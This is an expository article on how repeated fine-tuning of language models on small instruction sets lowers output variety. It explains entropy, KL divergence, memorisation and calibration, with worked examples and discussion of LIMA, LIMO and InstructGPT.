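# Repeated fine-tuning on small instruction sets and the loss of output variety

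## Small instruction sets, repeated epochs and how variety is measured

A large language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous amount of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on prompts paired with good answers. Some of these instruction sets hold only a few hundred to a few thousand pairs, and the model is trained on the whole set many times. It memorizes much of the set and becomes worse at predicting answers it hasn't seen. It may also lose variety. Given the same prompt a hundred times, it might produce fewer different answers than the people who wrote the training examples would have. The usual training curves can't show whether this has happened, because they combine lost variety with other kinds of error.

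### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Pretraining adjusts the model's numerical parameters to give more probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. The resulting base model continues text of any kind. It may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or the rest of an imaginary forum thread.

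Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to a set of prompts and written answers. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a work on long written chains of reasoning, give the loss on one prompt x with answer tokens y₁ … y_T as

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers usually count only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. They also tend to report the average per token, so that long and short answers can be compared. The demonstrator is the person or model that wrote the answer, and a demonstrator that is a language model is called a teacher. SFT is often only the first step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes preference tuning and reinforcement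 learning after it.

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. To check whether the model is learning anything beyond that set, researchers hold back some examples as a validation set and compute the loss on those too. Kopiczko and colleagues, for instance, held back 1,000 random examples. Validation loss is the average negative log-probability of these unseen answers, and perplexity is its exponential. When training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is fitting its training examples at the expense of similar ones it hasn't seen. In the extreme case it memorises, giving nearly all the probability to the recorded answer to a training prompt. Token accuracy, the share of answer tokens for which the model's top choice matches the recorded one, is a common but loose sign of memorisation. A matching top choice counts in full even if it has only 51% of the probability,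 so token accuracy can reach 100% while other tokens keep substantial probability.

A program writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities. Before each draw, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it, but the order of the options stays the same. For example, a temperature of 0.7 changes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to about 69%, 26% and 5%.

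Many programs also exclude the least likely options. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared their assistant with commercial ones in *LIMA*, they used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most likely options that together reach 90%. In the example, this removes the third option. A user may therefore see little variety even when the model's own probabilities are fairly spread out. For a fair measurement of the effect of training, researchers have to keep the sampling settings fixed or work with the probabilities directly.

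### How many epochs published recipes use

LIMA is the best-known example of fine-tuning on a small instruction set. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used 50 held-out prompts to pick checkpoints by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, so the model that people rated had been trained on each example at most ten times.

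Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, carried the idea over to competition mathematics and trained for 15 epochs as well, on 800 problems with worked solutions. (An earlier version of their work used 817.)

Recipes for broader or larger collections repeat the data fewer times. *OLMo* (2024) reports three epochs on TÜLU V2, a public mixture of instruction data, with settings chosen through small pilot experiments. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025), which presents a large dataset of reasoning traces, reports five epochs of SFT for its two main models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and three for smaller experiments on the length of the reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues write that current pipelines use millions of SFT examples, citing Olmo 3.

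Kopiczko and colleagues used much longer repetition in their 2026 experiments. They trained models on sets of 200 to 51,200 reasoning traces for between 1 and 256 epochs. They limited each run to 51,200 model updates, so only the set of 200 could reach 256 epochs, and the largest set had one. These controlled comparisons don't show that any developer has released a model trained this way, but the researchers do recommend repetition as a practical method.

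The number of epochs shows how often a model trains on each example, but not how much each pass changes the model. LIMA used batches of 32 examples, which makes about 470 updates over 15 epochs. LIMO used batches of 64, which makes fewer than 200 updates. Kopiczko and colleagues updated after every example, so one epoch on their largest set involves a hundred times as many updates as the whole LIMA run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.000002 for OLMo, 0.00001 at the start of LIMA's training and 0.00008 for the smaller OmniThought model. Fifteen epochs may therefore leave a model much closer to memorisation in one recipe than in another.

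### Entropy, loss and the gap between them

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a distribution q over possible answers y to one prompt,

H(q) = − Σ q(y) log q(y)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and greatest when all answers are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

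Let q now stand for the demonstrators: q(y) is how often they would give answer y to this prompt. H(q) is then the demonstrator entropy. Let p be the model's distribution. The average loss of the model on answers that the demonstrators write is the cross-entropy

H(q, p) = − Σ q(y) log p(y)

To separate what is in it, write log p(y) as log q(y) − log [q(y)/p(y)] and put that into the sum. The first part gives back the entropy of q, and the second gives a term called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

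expected loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

Demonstrator entropy is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people answer the same question in different ways and the next answer can't be predicted with certainty. The KL divergence is the additional loss from errors in the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every answer the same probability as the demonstrators do. The same identity holds for a whole validation set when both terms are averaged over prompts.

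A small invented case shows what the loss can and cannot tell. Say that demonstrators answer an offer of a drink with "tea" 60% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%. Their entropy is 0.90 nats. Four models might do as follows, with all values in nats:

| Model's probabilities for tea, coffee, water | Model's entropy | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
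| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 0.90 |

The model that outputs "tea" nine times in ten is less varied than the demonstrators, and the model that spreads its answers evenly is more varied, but both have a loss above the minimum. The model that outputs "water" most often has the highest loss of all, with exactly as much variety as the demonstrators. Validation loss can therefore rise when variety falls, increases or stays the same.

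A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. In the same table, the "tea" model gives 90% to something that happens 60% of the time, so it is overconfident. For a single question, overconfidence in the favourite and too little spread are the same fault. Over many questions, a model can have one fault without the other, because calibration requires only that outcomes given a 90% probability occur 90% of the time on average.

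In practice q is hard to observe because instruction sets normally hold one answer per prompt. That is enough to estimate the expected loss over many prompts, but splitting the loss into its two terms takes several demonstrator answers to the same prompt. Even then, direct counting works best for short answers, such as the options in a survey, because two people hardly ever write the same paragraph. Ye and colleagues had several correct solutions from different models for 500 of their problems, but they used them to compare better and worse solutions, not to measure how much the solutions varied.

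How narrow a model looks also depends on whom one counts as the demonstrators. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues took the top-voted answer to each Stack Exchange question, then dropped answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters and answers in the first person. Stack Exchange posters are a far more varied group than the filtered set suggests, so a model that matched the filtered answers perfectly would look narrow compared with the whole forum.

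### Four meanings of "diversity"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a training run can push them in different directions.

The spread of probability over the next token is the most direct kind of variety to measure. One computes the entropy of the model's probabilities at each position in a text, then averages over positions. The average for answers the model wrote can differ a good deal from the average for the demonstrators' answers, which contain words the model would not have produced.

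Variety among several answers to one prompt is closer to what a user would notice. To measure it, researchers draw many answers and count how often two of them match. In the drinks example, two demonstrators agree 46% of the time, and two draws from the "tea" model agree 82% of the time. The collision ratio compares these rates. For longer answers, researchers can replace exact matches with a score for similarity in wording or meaning.

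Token entropy is a poor guide to this second property. A model that has memorised two different 400-token essays, and chooses between them with equal probability at the first word, would average only 0.002 nats per token. That looks like total collapse, yet half of all pairs of its answers are different essays. A model that always recommends the same restaurant, but picks at random between two synonyms at every fifth word, would average 0.14 nats per token, about eighty times as much.

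Variety across prompts is how much answers to different questions differ. A simple measure pools one answer per prompt and computes the share of word sequences that occur only once in the pool. Zhou and colleagues wanted little stylistic variety across prompts. They collected diverse prompts but wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, and many of those answers open by acknowledging the question. A model trained on them should sound more alike across prompts, even if it could still suggest many different trips to someone planning a holiday. Conversely, a model with one fixed answer for each of a thousand prompts scores well on variety across prompts but has no variety within any of them.

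Low repetition within a single text is also different from variety among answers. The type-token ratio divides the number of different tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. It falls as texts get longer, so a comparison needs texts of equal length. A model that recites the same paragraph whenever it gets a given prompt can have a high type-token ratio and no variety among its answers to that prompt. Sampling settings also affect repetition. Zhou and colleagues penalized tokens that had already occurred, which lowers repetition regardless of the training.

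Work on mathematics and programming often reports pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. This measure depends partly on variety and partly on accuracy. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never the rest, both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%. With four attempts, the first solves 94% of the problems and the second still solves 50%, a gap due entirely to variety. When two models differ in single-attempt accuracy, though, the more accurate one can have a higher pass@k even if its attempts are less varied.

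### Below the base model or below the demonstrators

Many reports of lost variety compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. One such finding is entropy collapse, a large fall in output entropy during training. This does not by itself show that the model has become less varied than the people or models that wrote its training examples, because the base model may have been more varied than they are.

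A base model spreads probability over all the ways a text might continue, including many that no helpful writer would choose. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If they are right, even a perfect fine-tuning run would lower entropy, because it would narrow a broad distribution to one part. Suppose that, on some set of prompts, the base model's output has an entropy of 2.5 nats and the demonstrators' writing has 0.9. Training should then lower the model's entropy to 0.9. If it fell to 0.4, the model's output would be less varied than the demonstrators' writing.

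Answering the question therefore requires measuring variety on the same prompts and in the same unit for the model before fine-tuning, the model after it, and the demonstrators. The choice of starting model also affects the comparison, because that model may already have lost some variety. LIMO's training began from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues began from base checkpoints with no instruction tuning. If the demonstrator is a single teacher model, its answers may vary much less than those of a group of people, so a student could match its teacher exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still be far less varied than human writers.

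## Why memorising one answer per prompt lowers entropy

When SFT trains on one fixed answer per prompt, the model with the lowest loss gives that answer every time. If the demonstrators kept supplying new answers, the same loss would be lowest for a model as varied as they are.

### Fresh answers and recorded answers

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a season, and people answer spring, summer, autumn and winter equally often. The entropy of their answers is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. With unlimited fresh data, the model would see this prompt many times, each with a new person's answer. Its average loss, H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), would be lowest when it gives each season a probability of 25%.

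An instruction set usually has one answer to the prompt, say "autumn", and the model trains on the same one in every epoch. The identity still holds, with the frequencies in the dataset, q̂, in place of q:

training loss = H(q̂) + KL(q̂ ‖ p)

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, derives that the next-token prediction loss is lowest when the model reproduces the recorded frequencies in every context. *LLM Biases* (2026) includes a proof of the same result for a finite list of contexts, where the best prediction in each context is the histogram q̂ of the outcomes recorded there. If the only recorded answer to a prompt is "autumn", q̂ gives it 100% and H(q̂) is zero. The lowest possible training loss on that prompt is then zero, and a model can reach it only by having zero entropy there.

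Thrampoulidis considers it very unlikely that every context in ordinary text has only one continuation. A phrase such as "She is excellent at her role as a" appears many times in a large corpus with different next words. In SFT, however, each answer token's context includes the whole prompt and the answer so far, so each context occurs only once if every prompt is distinct. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) accordingly describes SFT as training towards a "one-hot" target, which puts all the probability on the recorded token.

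The individual updates lead to the same two results. A language model computes a score for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. The loss pushes the score of option j by an amount proportional to

1{j = y} − p(j)

where the first term is 1 for the recorded answer y and 0 for everything else. If all four seasons have 25%, an example with "autumn" pushes its score up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. With fresh data, a quarter of the examples have "autumn", so the average push on its score is ¼ × 0.75 − ¾ × 0.25 = 0, and the model stays calibrated. If "autumn" is the answer in every epoch, the pushes never cancel.

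The model never quite reaches zero entropy, because softmax gives every option some probability as long as the scores are finite. Thrampoulidis shows that the weights have to grow without limit for the loss to approach its minimum. The updates also get weaker along the way. If training adjusted the four scores directly in small steps, bringing "autumn" from 25% to 97% would take three times as much training as bringing it to 90%, and bringing it to 99% would take nearly nine times as much. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the decline of the alternatives as exponential. An exponential decline is too fast for this simple case, although AdamW, the training algorithm used in that paper, rescales weak updates and can make up much of the difference.

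Repeated training brings models close to the recorded answers. Kopiczko and colleagues found near-perfect token accuracy after 16 epochs on either 200 or 3,200 examples. Models learn some answers sooner than others. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracks copying from training examples over eight epochs and reports that examples a model later reproduced word for word generally showed more partial copying in the epochs before. Partway through a run, a model may therefore have almost no entropy on some training prompts and plenty on others.

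### How loss can rise while answers stay good

Say that training stops when the model gives "autumn" 97% and the other seasons 1% each. Its entropy on this prompt is 0.168 nats, about an eighth of the people's. Now a user asks it to name a suit of playing cards, which no training prompt did. Assume that people choose the four suits equally often too, and that the model is as sure about suits as it is about seasons, with 97% on hearts and 1% on each of the others. Its expected loss on a person's answer is

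−¼ ln 0.97 − ¾ ln 0.01 = 3.46 nats

| | Calibrated model | Memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four answers | 0.25 each | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.386 | 0.168 |
| Loss on the recorded training answer (nats) | 1.386 | 0.030 |
| Expected loss on a new prompt (nats) | 1.386 | 3.46 |
| Chance that two answers match | 25% | 94% |

The memorising model's loss on new prompts is two and a half times as high, but each of its answers is one a person would give, whichever suit it prefers. Someone who grades one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down, and would notice a problem only after asking several times.

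Loss can also rise because a model's answers are bad. If the model gave 97% probability to "triangles" and split the rest evenly among the four real card suits, its expected loss would be 4.89 nats. On a plot of validation loss, both models would look like ordinary overfitting.

Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, with loss rising on test problems while accuracy holds, and named it "over-memorization". They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, and computed perplexity on one reference solution per test problem. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, perplexity rose from 1.82 after two epochs to 4.08 after ten, while the share of problems solved went from 47.0% to 50.6%.

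They also trained on 300 examples from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That is about as many examples as the smallest instruction sets contain. Between the second and tenth epochs, perplexity on the remaining questions rose from 4.51 to 40.53, and accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy had little room to fall, so the programming result is better evidence that quality can be maintained as perplexity rises.

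In mathematics, accuracy held up only on problems similar to the training data. Between the third and tenth epochs, it rose from 75.6% to 76.4% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems like those used in training, but fell from an average of 60.2% to 58.1% on six less similar tests. Adding a harmless opening sentence to the GSM8K prompts also lowered accuracy more after the tenth epoch than after the third. Part of the rise in loss may therefore come from real mistakes, as in the "triangles" case.

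### Several recorded answers per prompt

With more answers per prompt, a model can memorise the dataset and keep some variety. Suppose the answers to the season prompt are drawn at random from people, and the model reproduces their frequencies exactly. If there are two answers, they match a quarter of the time, giving zero entropy, and differ three quarters of the time, giving ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the average is 0.520 nats. If there are four, all four seasons appear only 9% of the time. In more than half of cases, one season appears twice and two others once, giving 1.040 nats. The average with four answers is 0.918 nats, still a third below the 1.386 nats for people.

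The average entropy of the recorded answers stays below demonstrator entropy however many answers are recorded, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves for recorded frequencies in general. Each answer's recorded frequency is right on average, but the curve of −x log x bends downwards, so chance differences between samples lower the entropy more than they raise it. For large samples, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of possible answers and N the number recorded. If the possible answers are the four seasons, recording about 30 answers would reduce the shortfall to 0.05 nats. An open-ended prompt has far more than four acceptable answers and would need a much larger sample.

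Entropy is further limited in long answers because it all comes from the first token where the recorded answers differ. After that token, each answer has only one recorded continuation, as in the earlier example of two memorised essays.

Similar prompts can substitute for several answers to one prompt, as long as the model treats them as the same prompt. Thirty rewordings of the season question, each with a different person's answer, would then train it almost like thirty answers to one question. But a model that can tell the rewordings apart can memorise a separate answer for each. This may be one reason validation loss often falls before it rises. Early in training the model learns what similar prompts have in common, and later it fits details specific to each one.

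### Why confidence might carry over to new prompts

None of this proves that the model will be as sure about card suits as about seasons. It could memorise the recorded answer to every training prompt and still give 25% to each suit. Its training loss would then be near zero, and its expected loss on the new prompt would be 1.386 nats. A model that is 97% sure on every prompt can have the same training loss. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes mode collapse, a severe loss of variety, to training on a single recorded sequence. The loss formula alone implies this only for the recorded contexts. For other prompts, the outcome depends on how training on one prompt changes the model's predictions on others.

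Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into parts. After one update on a prompt xᵤ with recorded answer yᵤ, the log-probabilities for another prompt xₒ change by about

Δ log p(y | xₒ) ≈ −η · A(xₒ) · K(xₒ, xᵤ) · G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

Here η is the learning rate. G is the model's prediction minus the one-hot target, which is the difference from the season example with its sign reversed. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change in parameters made for one prompt moves the scores for the other. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities and depends on the model's current prediction for xₒ. In the researchers' demonstration with handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also makes the model more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

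The answers about suits stay spread out if K between the season prompt and the suit prompt is near zero, and shift with every update if it is large. Different training prompts may shift the suit answers in different directions, and those shifts partly cancel, as they do with fresh data.

Fine-tuning can make a model more confident in general, because the increases in confidence from different training prompts need not cancel out. Once the recorded answer is the model's top choice on a training prompt, multiplying all the scores by a number above one lowers the loss on that prompt, whatever the answer is. The growing weights in Thrampoulidis's analysis have a similar effect, and a model uses the same weights to score answers to new prompts, so its confidence may rise there too. Suppose a model asked for the suit of a randomly drawn card starts with 40% on hearts and 20% on each of the other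 suits. Multiplying the scores by five changes these probabilities to 91% and 3%, as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would. The expected loss rises from 1.44 to 2.69 nats, although the model has learned nothing about cards. Thrampoulidis studied how a linear model with fixed representations of its contexts fits its training set, so applying the result to new prompts is an inference.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The average log-probability of the recorded answer rose from −130 to −90 within eight epochs. Paraphrases of it, and a less preferred answer to the same prompt, gained a little probability at first and then lost it. Random word sequences lost probability throughout. In the researchers' explanation,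 training on the recorded answer also makes similar answers more likely, but this effect weakens as the model fits the recorded answer. The alternatives then lose probability because all probabilities have to add up to one.

The season example has no such early gain because it treats the four answers as unrelated options. Real answers share words and style, so a short run can make several good answers more likely, and a longer one can reverse the gain. But answers recorded for other training prompts kept gaining probability even on questions they didn't fit, which is clear evidence that what a model learns from one prompt spreads to others.

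The researchers also tracked how peaked the next-token distribution was, using a measure that rises with the chance that two draws match. During SFT it rose fastest along the recorded answer. All these curves come from training prompts, so they show probability moving away from alternative answers on those prompts, but not whether the same happens on unseen ones. The paper also describes a "squeezing effect" in preference training, where pushing down a rejected answer sends most of the freed probability to the output that was already most likely. This doesn't apply to SFT, which has no rejected answers.

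The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. For language models, Ren and Sutherland checked this with an indirect lower bound, because computing K directly would take too long. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) adds some support, reporting that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps much the same direction. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already had.

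Ruan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on unseen prompts. They compared the models from the third and tenth epochs on GSM8K and found that most of the later model's answers had an average token probability above 0.9. Its calibration error was 0.204, against 0.145 for the earlier model. Average token probability is only a rough measure of confidence in a final answer, since a correct solution can still use unusual words. But the later model had become more confident with almost no change in accuracy.

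The later model's answers also varied less. A score for distinct word sequences fell from 47.7 to 37.7, and a score for differences in meaning fell from 9.1 to 6.6. The earlier model was slightly less accurate on a single attempt but solved more problems when given three or more. Ruan and colleagues add that the later model had far more trouble than the earlier one, but with largely the same tokens. Sharper probabilities at the points where solutions diverge would produce this pattern. However, they compared two stages of training with each other, not with the demonstrators.

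Other processes could reduce variety without memorisation. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the narrowing to models neglecting rare patterns in the training set and forgetting earlier knowledge. Either could affect new prompts even after a single epoch. To separate these causes from memorisation, researchers would need to vary the number of epochs while keeping the number of updates fixed.

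Answer quality may depend mostly on what the model learns before it memorises. Kang et al. (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, link test performance to a model's accuracy on training problems before it starts to copy the recorded solutions. If the useful learning happens at that stage, later epochs could make the model more confident and its answers less varied without changing accuracy much.

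### Why mode covering does not settle the matter

According to a standard argument, maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, should protect variety. It minimises KL(q ‖ p), which becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that people give. A model therefore does better by covering all the common answers than by concentrating on one, and so researchers call this divergence mode-covering. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is mode-seeking and allows a model to ignore some common answers. By this argument, a model's output distribution after SFT should, if anything, be too spread out.

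That is a good argument when the answers are freshly sampled, but in a fixed dataset the sum runs over recorded answers only. The model with 97% on "autumn" has covered the only mode in its data. Its training loss is 0.03 nats, with no further penalty for giving little probability to spring, summer and winter. The loss also doesn't require a model to give probability to unseen text, although *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that covering all the training points forces it to "fill in the gaps" in this way. A model fills the gaps to the extent that it treats similar contexts alike, or if training stops before it has fitted the set.

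*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) offers a reason why pretrained models spread their probability widely. They often train for a single epoch, so each update uses new text and the model must leave some probability for unlikely words. Training for fifteen epochs on a thousand examples removes most of the need to do this.

Changing the direction of the divergence would not help either. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points out that mode-seeking typically helps when a model can't represent its target exactly, because the two directions then have different solutions. A large model can fit a few hundred single answers almost perfectly, so both directions lead it to put nearly all the probability on each prompt's recorded answer.

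The mode-covering penalty does return in the validation loss, but a few cases can account for most of it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that cross-entropy can be very large or even infinite because the model misses a small share of answers, even if it gives reasonable probability to nearly all the others. For instance, a model could match people exactly on 95% of new prompts and have a loss of 43 nats on people's answers to the other 5%. Its average loss would be about 3.46 nats, the same as that of the model that is 97% sure of one suit every time.

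A model with low entropy can still give the alternatives some probability. The memorising model gives clubs 1%, so a user would need 100 draws on average to see it, compared with four among people. With the nucleus sampling at 0.9 that Zhou and colleagues used, clubs would never appear.

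## InstructGPT and LIMA: validation loss against rated quality

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is an early example of a model trained well past the point of lowest validation loss. LIMA was trained the same way a year later, on a dataset about one thirteenth the size. In both cases more training improved the ratings, but each answer was rated on its own.

### Sixteen epochs in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3 in three stages. First, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 on answers that about 40 contractors had written to prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement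 learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its outputs scored higher on the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. They report that the models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but that further training still improved both the reward-model score and human preference ratings. They cite a similar finding by Wu et al. from 2021. They then chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts, which is a prediction of human preference, instead of by validation loss, the usual criterion.

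InstructGPT states the result in one sentence without values, so readers can't tell how far the validation loss rose or whether the ratings were still improving at the 16th epoch.

The reward model was a reasonable guide to what people liked. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, while two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. But the reward model scores one answer at a time, so a model gets no lower score for writing the same good story every time. About 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended writing (text generation and brainstorming), and one of the researchers' illustrative prompts is a request for a short story about a bear at the beach.

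### LIMA's thousand examples

The 1,000 examples in LIMA differ greatly in length, so the number of examples from each source is a poor measure of how much of the training text came from that source. The last column of this table comes from multiplying the counts and average lengths that Zhou and colleagues give.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Share of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
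| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Judging by average lengths, about half of the text LIMA learned to predict consists of how-to articles. The share would be somewhat lower if those averages were calculated before the researchers trimmed texts to 2,048 tokens. Answers the researchers wrote themselves, in the tone they wanted for an assistant, make up only a tenth.

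LIMA followed InstructGPT in using residual dropout, which randomly sets part of each layer's output to zero during training. This makes it harder for a model to fit a training example by relying on one exact combination of internal values. LIMA raised the dropout rate from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top, or 0.2 in smaller models. InstructGPT used a rate of 0.2.

The 50 prompts used to choose checkpoints had no reference answers, so the researchers could not compute a loss on them and instead judged the model's responses. They picked checkpoints from between the 5th and 10th epochs, after roughly 155 to 315 updates.

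### Perplexity and rated quality rose together

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoints by hand because perplexity was a misleading guide to answer quality. In an appendix, they compare perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples with the quality of the model's answers, which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Both rose as training went on. The researchers saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data. They write, confusingly, that perplexity "negatively correlates" with quality, presumably meaning that answers improved as perplexity worsened.

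The result fits the argument that a model can become overconfident while each of its answers stays good, like the model that names one card suit nearly every time. But perplexity could also have risen because all the held-out text came from Stack Exchange, while 60% of the training examples did not. A model that picks up the style of wikiHow, or learns to open by acknowledging the question, becomes worse at predicting forum answers even if its entropy doesn't fall.

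The quality curve has a weakness too. The grading instructions award the top score partly for making an answer easy to read with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model that learned to format every answer like a wikiHow article could score higher without improving the content, and its answers would become more uniform.

A later experiment shows how much style can influence such a grader. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples for three epochs and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained copy answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems correctly and the other copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24%. GPT-4o's preferences followed accuracy on questions that require combining several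 facts, so the problem may be worst where a friendly explanation can hide a wrong result.

People also rated LIMA well. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other assistants on 300 test prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which the researchers had trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples. The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, judging half to be excellent and finding six that failed to meet the prompt's requirements. These comparisons used only the finished model, so they show that a model trained for several epochs on 1,000 examples can be good, but not that people preferred later checkpoints to earlier ones. The paper's only evidence for that preference is ChatGPT's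 grades and the researchers' own choices of checkpoint.

Ratings could improve because entropy falls. Suppose an early checkpoint has a 1% chance at each token of choosing a word that spoils the answer. Only 5% of 300-token answers would then avoid all such words. That share would rise to 74% if further training cut the chance to 0.1%. Lower entropy would also make unusual but good words less likely. People use those words, so the loss on human-written answers would rise.

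Lowering the temperature has much the same effect without any training, so one could compare answers sampled from an early checkpoint at a lower temperature with those from a later checkpoint. If they were equally good, the extra epochs would have added little beyond sharper probabilities. Zhou and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their human study already used a temperature of 0.7 and removed the least likely words, so sharper probabilities alone may not explain why LIMA did so well in it.

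### What LIMA's ablations measured

LIMA's main results and its perplexity appendix contain no measure of output variety. In the human study, each model gave one answer per prompt.

The ablations, which compare different training sets, came closer to measuring output variety. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on each set and sampled five answers from every model for each test prompt. They had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each answer and reported the average. They did not report how many words each pair of answers shared, though this would have been easy to count.

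In these experiments, "diversity" refers to the training prompts. Models trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, which cover many kinds of questions, scored higher than models trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all how-to questions. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. A 16-fold increase in the number of filtered examples made no difference. These results do not show whether a model trained on varied prompts gives varied answers to any one prompt.

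Zhou and colleagues note in their discussion that an "unlucky sample during decoding" can produce a weak answer. This suggests that LIMA's answers had not become identical, since sampling would make no difference if the model always gave the same answer to a prompt. The remark is only an impression, and we can infer little from it about how many good answers the model could give.

The researchers also made the training answers somewhat uniform on purpose, because preliminary tests showed that a consistent format improved the model. They wrote their own answers in one tone and replaced the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article", with "The following answer". Up to a fifth of the training set may therefore begin with the same three words. A LIMA model that often opens this way has learned a pattern in its data. Showing that it had lost variety beyond this pattern would require finding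 that it uses the phrase more often than the training answers do for the same kind of question, or that the content after the opening varies less.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues' "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and alignment mainly teaches format. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, because learning a format takes far less data than learning facts and skills.

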